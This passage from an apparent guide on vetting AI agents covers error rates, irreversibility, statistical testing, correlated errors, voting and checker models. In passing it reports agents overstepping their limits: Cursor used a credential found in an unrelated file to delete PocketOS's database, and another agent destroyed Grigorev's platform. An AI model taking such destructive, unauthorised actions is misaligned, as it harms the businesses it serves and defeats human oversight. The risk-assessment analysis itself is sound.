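An email telling a customer that a parcel left today cannot be undone, but if the parcel actually left yesterday, hardly anyone will care. The default policy that Waghmare and Sufi suggest would still require a person to authorise the email, because it delivers information to an outsider. They do say that reversibility is no substitute for judging how serious an action is. But their software would ask for permission often. When they replayed recorded agent runs, only 119 of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had succeeded would have finished without a request.

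The opposite mistake, assuming an error can be undone without considering how long it might go unnoticed, is more dangerous. Suppose the agent changes a supplier's bank details to the wrong account number. Anybody could correct the number in seconds, but if nobody notices for two months, the company will send two months of payments to a stranger. Or suppose the agent deletes the notes on customers who haven't ordered for a year. The company keeps backups for 30 days, but nobody opens those records until the Christmas mailing, when the notes can no longer be recovered.

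An error can be undone only if somebody notices it in time. A 48-hour delay on deletions is a good safeguard on a Tuesday, but it would not protect a company that checks nothing for 63 hours over the weekend.

### Singapore's framework and one company's tiers

Governments have begun to ask companies for this kind of assessment. Version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (May 2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), guides organisations that deploy agents and treats risk as a combination of impact and likelihood.

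The impact of an error depends on how much error the field tolerates, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or external systems, how much it can do (especially whether it can change things or only read them), and whether its actions are reversible. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can easily reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organisation. It adds that a change creating an obligation, such as a contract or sale, may be hard to reverse.

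Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task, its exposure to external systems, whether an outside party supplies or runs the agent, and the complexity of the system as a whole. External systems affect both likelihood and impact because they can expose the agent to malicious instructions and the agent can damage them.

These are sensible things to check, but the framework gives no scale for them and no rule for combining them. The ten factors also leave out how long an error goes unnoticed, although IMDA warns elsewhere that agents may act too fast for anyone to step in. The framework is also unfinished. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported in October that the government was strengthening its rules for more autonomous agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee,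 2026) reported that IMDA released a starter kit for testing them a week later.

IMDA includes a case study of Dayos, a business-software company that replaced its system for internal IT requests with an agent. Dayos first scored every type of request on three questions. How bad is it if the agent gets this wrong? Can anyone undo the action? Is it realistic for a human to review each step? The scores put the requests into three tiers:

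| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, questions about status | Resolve them with the user's confirmation; a reviewer audits a selection biweekly |
| 30% | Corrections to accounting categories, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Changes to live software, security settings and permissions | Nothing |

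Before the agent went live, Dayos classified types of IT support request instead of approving or rejecting IT support as a whole. It also asked whether human review was realistic, which companies often take for granted. Retiring the old system took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licences.

But the case study gives no error rates for any tier, so we can't tell whether Dayos drew the lines in the right places. The agent may make hardly any mistakes in the 60% it handles alone, or many that the audits miss. We also don't know whether the engineers who approve the middle tier ever reject anything.

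Dayos includes access requests in its lowest tier, which it describes as fully reversible. Waghmare and Sufi classify access changes as hard to recover from, and they seem right. If the agent gives the wrong person access to the payroll, an administrator can withdraw it in a minute, but that person may already have read everyone's salary. The user's confirmation offers little protection, since someone who wants access is unlikely to object to getting it. The audits cover only a selection of requests, so the mistake might never be discovered. The case study doesn't explain how such a request differs from the permission changes that the agent isn't allowed to make.

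### How common irreversible actions are

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how often agents take actions that can't be undone. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through its public API, and had its model Claude classify them. Claude judged 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, to be irreversible. A human appeared to have some involvement in 73% of the calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard.

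The 0.8% still comes to about 8,000 calls in the sample, and a single call deleted PocketOS's database. The figure also depends heavily on how agents work. If a coding agent edits files 500 times and then releases the result to customers once, only 0.2% of its calls are irreversible. Anthropic acknowledges that agents that make many small calls like this are overrepresented, and nearly half the sample came from software engineering. If a company's agent mostly writes to customers, a third of its actions could easily be irreversible.

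The study also covers only one provider. Claude assigned the labels, and Anthropic's researchers checked some by hand and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. Anthropic often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test. It also couldn't reliably link calls into longer sessions, which matters because the danger may come from the sequence. Replacing a new file with an old one is harmless in itself, and so is deleting duplicates, but together they destroyed Grigorev's platform.

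Anthropic also found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Some of the rise may reflect people changing the default setting, which requires approval for each action. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

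That is a reasonable way to supervise work that goes wrong slowly. It can't stop a deletion that takes nine seconds, and it fails if the person watching doesn't recognise the mistake. Grigorev was watching when the agent's output showed that it would run the destructive command. If a company's list relies on a human to catch an error, somebody should check that the human still reviews the action and has enough time to stop it.

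### Losses that end the business

Once the list is complete, the company can check whether it could absorb each exposure in full and carry on much as before. If it could, a low error rate may be enough, subject to the remaining steps. If not, it should either reduce the exposure, for instance by removing a permission, or hold the action to the stricter standard of understood failures.

Many companies would rather multiply each loss by its probability and see whether the agent pays for itself on average. This works well for refunds because the company pays thousands of them, so good and bad days even out, and the losses won't put it out of business first.

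Weighing the expected loss against the savings works badly when one loss would end the business. Suppose a company is worth $4 million and an agent's database work saves it $30,000 a year, but each year there is a 1 in 200 chance that the agent destroys so many records that the company has to close. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, so the agent appears to gain the company $10,000 a year.

An investor who owned a thousand such companies might accept this, because about five would close each year, at a total cost of $20 million, while the rest would together save nearly $30 million. But the owner of a single company faces an almost 10% chance of closure over 20 years, and a company that has closed can't earn the money back. The $4 million also leaves out what the company's staff and customers would lose.

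Setting a higher price for closure could fix the calculation in principle, but the result would still depend on a probability that nobody has measured. If the real chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss doubles to $40,000 and the agent is a bad investment even on average. To tell these two chances apart at 2,400 database changes a year, the company would have to distinguish one disaster in 480,000 changes from one in 240,000.

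## Step two: find out whether testing can establish the required error rate

Telling one disaster in 480,000 changes from one in 240,000 would take a great many tests. Before running any, the company should work out what error rate it needs. For small losses that add up, the highest acceptable rate is

$$\frac{\text{tolerable loss per year}}{\text{actions per year}\times\text{loss per error}}$$

Suppose the agent pays 100,000 refunds a year, a wrong refund costs up to $50, and the company will accept $100,000 a year in mistakes. The agent can then get up to 2% of its refunds wrong. For a loss that would end the business, the company decides what yearly chance of that loss it will accept, then divides that chance by the number of actions the agent takes in a year. If it accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing the database, and the agent makes 2,400 changes a year, each change can have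 at most a 1 in 2.4 million chance of destroying the database.

### The rule of three

If an agent fails each trial with probability $p$, and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. After a clean test, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$$

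For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so the bound is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, 3,000 clean trials support a claim that the error rate is below 0.1%. Turned round, the rule gives the number of clean trials that a required rate demands:

| Action | What the company will accept | Actions a year | Highest acceptable error rate | Clean trials needed |
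|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a refund | $100,000 a year in mistakes | 100,000 | 2% | 150 |
| Send a reply | Ten replies a year that reveal another customer's data | 20,000 | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| Change the database | A 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing it | 2,400 | 1 in 2.4 million | 7.2 million |

If the company can't run as many trials as the last column lists, it can't use a low error rate to justify the action, however good the agent's record looks. It then has to reduce the possible loss or show that it understands the failures.

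A run with no errors is the shortest test that can succeed, but often not the best one. An agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong is good enough for the company, but has only a 22% chance of paying 150 refunds without a mistake. A longer test that allows some errors gives such an agent a better chance of passing. Ten wrong refunds in 1,000 give an upper bound of about 1.7% on the error rate, which is within the company's limit.

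The 95% also assumes that the company tests one agent once. If 20 agents each had an error rate of 0.1%, on average one of them would get through 3,000 trials without a failure. A company that tries 20 models or sets of instructions and keeps the one with the clean record may have picked the luckiest one.

### Ten thousand copies for 114 years

Butler and Finelli calculated how long this kind of testing would take for software that controls aircraft or nuclear reactors. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take about 114 years to appear. A reliable estimate would take even longer, because it requires more than one failure.

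Their calculation has an exception. If testing one input takes $R$ seconds, the system receives $N$ inputs per mission, and the required failure probability per mission is $P$, the expected time to the first failure is

$$\frac{RN}{P}$$

A flight-control system may receive ten inputs a second, so $N$ is very large. A system that receives one input a day has few chances to fail on each mission, and developers can test years of its work in minutes. With $R$ at a tenth of a second and the same one-in-a-billion target, the expected test time falls to 32 years if the system receives one input an hour, 1.3 years if it receives one a day and 16 days if it receives one a month.

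Butler and Finelli did not expect this to help much. Slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and somebody has to check whether each answer is correct, which can take longer than producing it.

### Can simulated agents use the exception?

The company's agent seems to qualify, since it makes only about ten database changes each working day and the company can run many copies at once. If a simulated change takes two minutes, 1,000 copies could complete 7.2 million in ten days. At ten cents a run, the test would cost $720,000, or 24 times what the agent's database work saves in a year. Computing costs may well fall, but the company would still need realistic tests and a way to grade them.

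*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a reactor test that met both requirements. An electricity company wanted to show that the software that shuts down its reactor would fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. It had a simulator that could produce demands in the same proportions as real use, and everyone accepted that testers could tell whether the software had responded correctly. The target was also modest, because the reactor had other protection, including a simple back-up system without software.

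The company with the agent has a harder job. Suppose it has kept records of the 12,000 changes its clerks made over the past five years. It could replay each one 600 times and reach 7.2 million runs, but it would still have tested only 12,000 different changes. If none of them involves a table name that appears in both databases, replaying them won't show what happens when one does. Repeated runs of the same change are also correlated, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs, which the rule of three requires.

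The agent's surroundings matter as much as the requests it receives. Cursor deleted PocketOS's database after finding a credential in an unrelated file. A simulation would have revealed this danger only if its designers had put a working credential where the agent could find it, and they probably wouldn't have done that unless they already suspected the problem. The test also provides little evidence about how the agent handles inputs chosen by an attacker.

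The most obvious disasters are the easiest to grade. A program can check 7.2 million times whether the database still exists, but it is much harder to check automatically whether the agent has merged two different customers who share a name. A person reviewing all the results at a minute each would need 120,000 hours, or about 60 working years.

An imperfect grader changes the calculation. If it misses half of all failures, 3,000 apparently clean trials can't support an upper bound on the failure rate lower than 0.2%. If it wrongly rejects one correct result in 200, a perfect agent will appear to fail about 15 times in 3,000 trials, and somebody will have to investigate each case.

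### After a failure

Suppose the agent passes 999 tests and deletes a table in the next one. Developers find the cause, fix it and want to test the agent again. How many tests should they run?

Starting the same test again ignores the failure, which is evidence that the system may have other faults. It looks strict because it also ignores the agent's 999 successes. Littlewood and Wright point out that a system allowed to retake the test indefinitely will eventually pass, whatever its true failure rate.

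For the reactor, they wanted 99% confidence that the software would fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. This requires about 4,600 clean demands. They began by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely and then updated on the test results, including the failure. If the software fails once, the length of the next test depends on when the failure happened:

| Demand on which the software first fails | Further clean demands needed |
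|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

Each row adds up to 6,635 demands, so repeating the original test is too lenient if the software fails early and stricter than necessary if it fails late. The total rises to 8,402 with two failures and to 18,778 with nine.

This rule doesn't treat the repair as an improvement, but it assumes that the repair introduced no new faults. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge this assumption, which is a bigger one for an AI agent. Fixing ordinary software may mean changing a few lines, but retraining a language model or rewriting its instructions can alter its behaviour on every task, so earlier successes may then be weak evidence of how it will perform. The assumption is easier to accept if the repair is a separate program that blocks the deletion, because the model stays the same. The company also faces this problem whenever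 its supplier replaces the model, even if nothing has gone wrong.

Littlewood and Wright had a further objection to bounds on the failure rate. If the company is 99% sure that the rate is below 0.1%, there is still a 1% chance that the rate is higher, perhaps much higher. They suggest asking directly how likely the system is to get through a given number of future demands. If every failure rate is equally likely at the start, the chance of $N$ more successes after $n$ clean trials is

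$$\frac{n+1}{n+N+1}$$

After a clean year of 2,400 database changes, the chance of a second clean year is therefore only about 50%. To be 99.9% sure of getting through the next year, the company would need about 2.4 million clean trials, which is still more than it can realistically test. This is a third of the earlier figure because the calculation averages over possible failure rates instead of bounding the rate with 95% confidence.

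### A low failure rate or no fault at all

The engineers could instead argue that the agent has no fault of the relevant kind. The software researchers Antonia Bertolino and Lorenzo Strigini compared these approaches in the 1990s. In the statistical approach, evidence should come from realistic testing or use and support a claim about the failure rate, while in the perfectionist approach it should show that the software has no defects.

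The choice matters more the longer the system is in use. If one change in 2.4 million destroys the database, the company has a 0.1% chance of losing it in one year and about a 2% chance over 20 years. Suppose instead that the engineers are 99.9% sure the agent has no way of deleting the database. If they are right, the agent will never delete it as long as nobody changes the agent's access, so the risk over 20 years is still at most 0.1%.

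Nobody could plausibly claim that a language model has no faults, but engineers can check a claim about what an agent's credentials allow by inspecting a short list of permissions and trying to get round them. They may still be wrong, and one failure is enough to disprove a claim that no fault exists, even though it can be consistent with a claimed failure rate. Crane believed that the credential Cursor found could only manage web domains, until a single deletion showed otherwise.

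### Errors over many steps

If an agent gets 1% of database changes wrong, it will complete a task that requires a hundred separate changes, all of them correct, only 37% of the time. To complete 99.9% of such tasks, it could get only about one change in 100,000 wrong.

This assumes that errors are independent and that one error ruins the task. But agents often notice their mistakes. If the agent catches and corrects nine errors in ten, its effective error rate falls to 0.1% per step and it completes about 90% of the tasks. However, a wrong assumption at step 3 can make every later step wrong.

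Testing the steps separately doesn't reduce the amount of testing. Demonstrating a 99.9% success rate on whole tasks takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure, or 300,000 steps if each task has 100. Demonstrating the equivalent rate for individual steps, one failure in 100,000, also takes about 300,000 steps without a failure. Testing whole tasks is usually better because it shows whether the agent recovers from its errors or makes them worse.

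### Why time horizons don't answer the question

A company that can't afford its own tests might look to published results. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports their "time horizons". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, though an agent may finish much faster. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

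In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

These results are important for understanding what agents can do, but they are little evidence of whether an agent can make a two-minute database change correctly 99.9% of the time. METR publishes 80% horizons but not 99% ones, which it says would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and could be distorted by a few broken tasks. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but the company couldn't work out from the trend alone how long a task the agent can do reliably today.

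Could the company calculate the figure from the published horizons? In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula for the horizon at any success rate $p$:

$$h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over one hour. If the 80% horizon was 1.2 hours, the formula gives a 99% horizon of 21 seconds and a 99.9% horizon of half a second.

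The last figure is not credible. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and those failures strongly affect the whole curve. When METR replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to more than two hours. The 99.9% horizon is then about 20 seconds, some 40 times the original figure. METR also tried a version that caps success at 99.5%, however easy the task. Under that cap, no task is short enough for the agent to succeed 99.9% of the time.

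Outside analysts have found other reasons not to extrapolate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a human 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, whereas difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the estimates of how long humans take. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

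An average success rate also hides differences between tasks, as it did for agents A and B. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had varied results on the rest. A company whose work resembled the first third could trust the agent much more than a 50% figure suggests, but it would have to test the agent on its own tasks to find out.

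Success rates on real work are lower than the benchmarks imply. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) examined how agents perform on OpenAI's own research. The agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates from METR's data of the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time with internal results from OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, which would exaggerate the gap. Even so, none of these success rates is close to the one the company needs for its database.

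### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability more directly. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA contains 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where the agent changes bookings and pays refunds. They ran each task five times under the same conditions, and also with reworded instructions, altered data formats and deliberate tool failures. Their twelve metrics fall into four groups:

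| Group | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost the same |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, and a score that combines the two |
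| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The overall score is the average of the first three groups, with safety kept apart so that averaging cannot hide a rare catastrophe.

The researchers found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, even though accuracy rose considerably. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it every time, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but some did noticeably worse when given reworded instructions. Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violation for every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which matters to a company whose agent pays refunds.

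An agent can be consistent without being successful. If $\hat p$ is an agent's success rate on repeated runs of a task, its outcome consistency is $(2\hat p-1)^2$. Five successes in five runs score 1, as do five failures, while four successes score only 0.36. Giving consistent failure a high score is sensible for a company that wants to know which tasks to withhold from an agent, but it means a high consistency score is useful only alongside the success rate.

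The study also shows how much test results depend on correct grading. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy was significantly higher on those tasks, and nearly all the agents also looked safer and more predictable. A wrong answer key can make an agent look overconfident by marking its confident, correct answers as errors.

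With so few tasks, the benchmarks are better for comparing agents than for approving dangerous actions. If an agent passed all 26 airline tasks, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate across similar tasks would be about 11%. A perfect record on GAIA's 165 tasks would lower the bound to 1.8%.

### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

Engineers have long tried to predict failure rates they can't measure. One method, the reliability growth model, tracks how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs and extends the trend. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug, and on 0.08% after they removed six. If the trend continued, the program would meet a one-in-a-billion target once they had removed 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

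Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic published a more promising method for language models in 2025. If one request in a test set produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a test that tries each request once will almost certainly miss it. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that each request will produce a dangerous answer, then look at the highest probabilities in the sample. After a suitable change of scale, these tend to rise along a straight line as the number of requests grows, so researchers can extend the line to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set.

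The team tested this on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and choosing actions that seek power. The forecasts could predict when such behaviours would emerge in up to 1,000 times as many requests as the test sample contained. If the same were true of the company's agent, its 12,000 recorded changes could support a forecast for 12 million, more than the 7.2 million the company needed to test.

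The company may struggle to make an accurate forecast. Researchers can often calculate the probability of a particular short answer directly from the model, but a deletion may depend on dozens of actions and on what each tool returns, so the company might have to run the same change thousands of times to estimate its probability. The forecast also assumes that future requests will resemble the sample, which would stop being true after a merger. If the forecast were too low by a factor of ten, the company would accept what it thought was a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of losing the database when the actual chance was 1 in 100.

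## Step three: check whether errors happen together

Most of the calculations so far assume that errors are independent, but errors can also happen together. For example, an agent that misreads the refund policy once could get a whole day's refunds wrong.

The average error rate can be the same either way. Suppose an agent handles $n$ cases and gets each one wrong with probability $p$. Let $r$ be the correlation between errors on any two cases, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two cases always go wrong together. The average number of errors is $np$ whatever $r$ is, but the variance of that number is

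$$np(1-p)[1+(n-1)r]$$

Each case contributes $p(1-p)$ to the variance, and each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of cases contributes $r$ times as much. There are so many pairs that even a tiny correlation matters. With 10,000 refunds and a 1% error rate, the agent makes 100 errors on average. If $r$ is 0, the standard deviation is about 10, so nearly every batch will contain between 70 and 130 errors. If $r$ is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 100.

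An average of 100 errors per monthly batch could mean that half the batches contain no errors and the other half contain 200. It could also mean that 99 batches in 100 contain about 90 errors and the remaining one contains nearly 1,100. A company with enough staff to correct 150 errors a month would cope easily if errors were independent. In the second pattern, it would cope for about eight years on average before having a month it couldn't handle. A year of testing would probably miss the problem.

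Correlation also makes tests less informative. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would reveal as much about the average error rate:

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

At $r$ = 0.01, 10,000 refunds give only as much information as 99 independent ones. The same formula applies if the company replays each of its 12,000 recorded database changes 600 times. If the correlation between runs of the same change is 0.1, the 7.2 million runs give as much information as about 118,000 independent ones. If each change either always succeeds or always fails, the runs give only as much information as 12,000 independent ones.

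### Where to look for correlation

The remedy depends on what makes the errors coincide, so the company should check four things separately:

| Errors that may coincide | Example | How to measure the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one task | The agent deletes the wrong table whenever it gets a certain request | Run each task ten times or more, and compare the variation between tasks with the variation between runs |
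| Copies of one model | A confusing policy notice misleads every copy on the same morning | Count errors per day and compare their variance with $np(1-p)$ |
| Different models | Models from three companies misread the same clause in a contract | Give them the same cases, with known answers, and correlate their errors |
| A worker and its checker | Both misread the refund policy, so the checker approves a wrong refund | Test the checker on mistakes the worker has really made |

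For copies of one model, the company may already have the data to estimate $r$. If its agents pay 400 refunds a day and get 1% wrong, the daily number of errors should have a standard deviation of about two. If it is actually six, the variance is about nine times too large, and $r$ is about 0.02. Part of this could come from the work, for example if Mondays bring harder refunds, so somebody should check what the bad days have in common. But copies of a model also have the same faults, and an update from the supplier can change every copy overnight.

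### Repeated runs and voting

For repeated runs, $r$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 for agent A, which has a 99% chance of success on every task, and 1 for agent B, which always fails the same task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes that benchmark results include it.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. The models were fairly consistent in which tools they used and in what order (a score of 0.87), but less so in the details they gave those tools (0.69). The company's agent might therefore decide to delete a duplicate entry on every run but not always pick the same entry. Comparing several proposed deletions before carrying one out could reveal this inconsistency.

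*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's error is consistent and how much is scattered. The researchers usually ran each question at least 30 times and split the error into bias (how far the average answer is from the right one) and variance (how much the answers differ from one another). The longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. This also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest ones, though the trend for hard questions was noisy.

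Scattered errors are easier to deal with. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers from several runs, the variance fell in proportion to the number of runs, while the bias stayed the same. They note that averaging is rarely practical for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't reset things and try again.

Voting works much better if it happens before each action. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system asked a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for answers until one led every other by three votes. If the model is right with probability $p$, and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins by a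 margin of $k$ votes with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Without voting, a model that is right 99.9% of the time would almost certainly fail. With a three-vote margin, the chance of a wrong move falls to about one in a billion, and the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. The system made every move correctly.

Several conditions made this possible. The researchers gave the model the strategy, so it only had to carry out one small step at a time. Each call included only the information needed for that step. The right answer was far likelier than any wrong one, and it was easy to tell whether two answers matched. The system also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because those answers were wrong more often and contributed to errors happening together.

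Errors rarely coincided between runs. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong both times. If it errs on about one move in 1,000, a correlation of 0.4 between the two runs' errors would have produced about four moves that were wrong both times. But a few moves in the full puzzle were unusually difficult for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

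The company could use voting to decide which two customer records to merge, since no records change until the vote is over. Voting would be less useful for writing replies to customers, because two good replies can be worded differently. It also wouldn't help with the shared table names, where the agent always fails. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right, the right answer wins a vote that requires a three-vote lead only 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that chance further.

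### Different programmers and different models

Engineers once hoped to avoid shared faults by having several teams write the same program separately. The programs would run side by side, and the majority would decide the output. If the teams' errors were independent, two programs would rarely fail on the same input.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson describe a 1984 test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar signals justified launching an interceptor missile. Twenty-three of the programs gave the right output on more than 99.9% of a million random tests. If the 27 programs had failed independently, more than one would have failed on about 126 of the tests. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those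 tests eight programs failed.

Students who had never met made the same subtle mistakes. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson concluded that such systems might be less reliable than the theory predicted, though they didn't claim that the method was useless. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

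In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 48 programs that passed the initial screening. At least two programs failed on the same test in 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs confused the smallest circle that encloses three points with the circle that passes through all three. Changing the agent or language often made no difference, and many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

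Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three failed 131 times. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the method is useful. But much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times, while the others averaged only about 173 failures. Almost a third of the groups still failed on some inputs, and the worst group failed on 419.

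Language models also share mistakes when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

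### Nine judges with two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much a panel of different models helps, using nine models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair came with labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The main test used 1,000 pairs.

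Kohli recorded which pairs each model got wrong and calculated the correlation between every two models' errors, which averaged 0.391. For $k$ judges with an average correlation of $\varphi$, the effective number is

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

This is the effective-sample-size formula applied to judges instead of cases, and here it gives 2.18 effective judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 2.6.

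The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them, so a company that treated unanimous answers as certain would be wrong about one time in eleven. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But a second test, on which the panel was right 88.7% of the time, gave a similar effective number of 2.48.

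Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied judges that choose the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91–93% of the time on one test, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

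Choosing models from different companies is therefore a weak safeguard. On the same test, strong judges from different companies shared about as many errors as three versions of Google's Gemini did. Changing the prompt made no difference there either. Models from different families shared fewer errors on one dataset but not on another.

Mixing strong and weak models reduced the correlation more. When Hossain and colleagues added five weak judges to six strong ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three strong models alone, at 93.3%. The mixed panel did best on a second test, where the strong models had less of an advantage. The researchers note that the effective number measures independence and doesn't predict how often a majority will be right.

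### A checker that makes the worker's mistakes

A company often cares about only two models, one that does the work and one that checks it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between these errors is $r$, the joint rate is

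$$p_1p_2+r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose the worker and the checker each misjudge 1% of refunds. If their errors are independent, both will misjudge one refund in 10,000, so the checker catches 99% of the worker's mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both will misjudge about 37 refunds in 10,000, and the checker catches only 63% of the worker's mistakes.

In one comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, models from the same family had an average correlation of 0.36, while models from different families averaged 0.26. In the refund example, that drop would raise the share of mistakes caught from 63% to 73%. In their own tests, however, pairing different families barely changed how often both models accepted a false claim, which was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. When the models' judgements were read another way, pairs from different families did slightly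 worse. Accuracy mattered more and correlation less in these tests because the models made many more errors than the refund agent. When both models are very accurate, nearly all their joint errors come from correlation.

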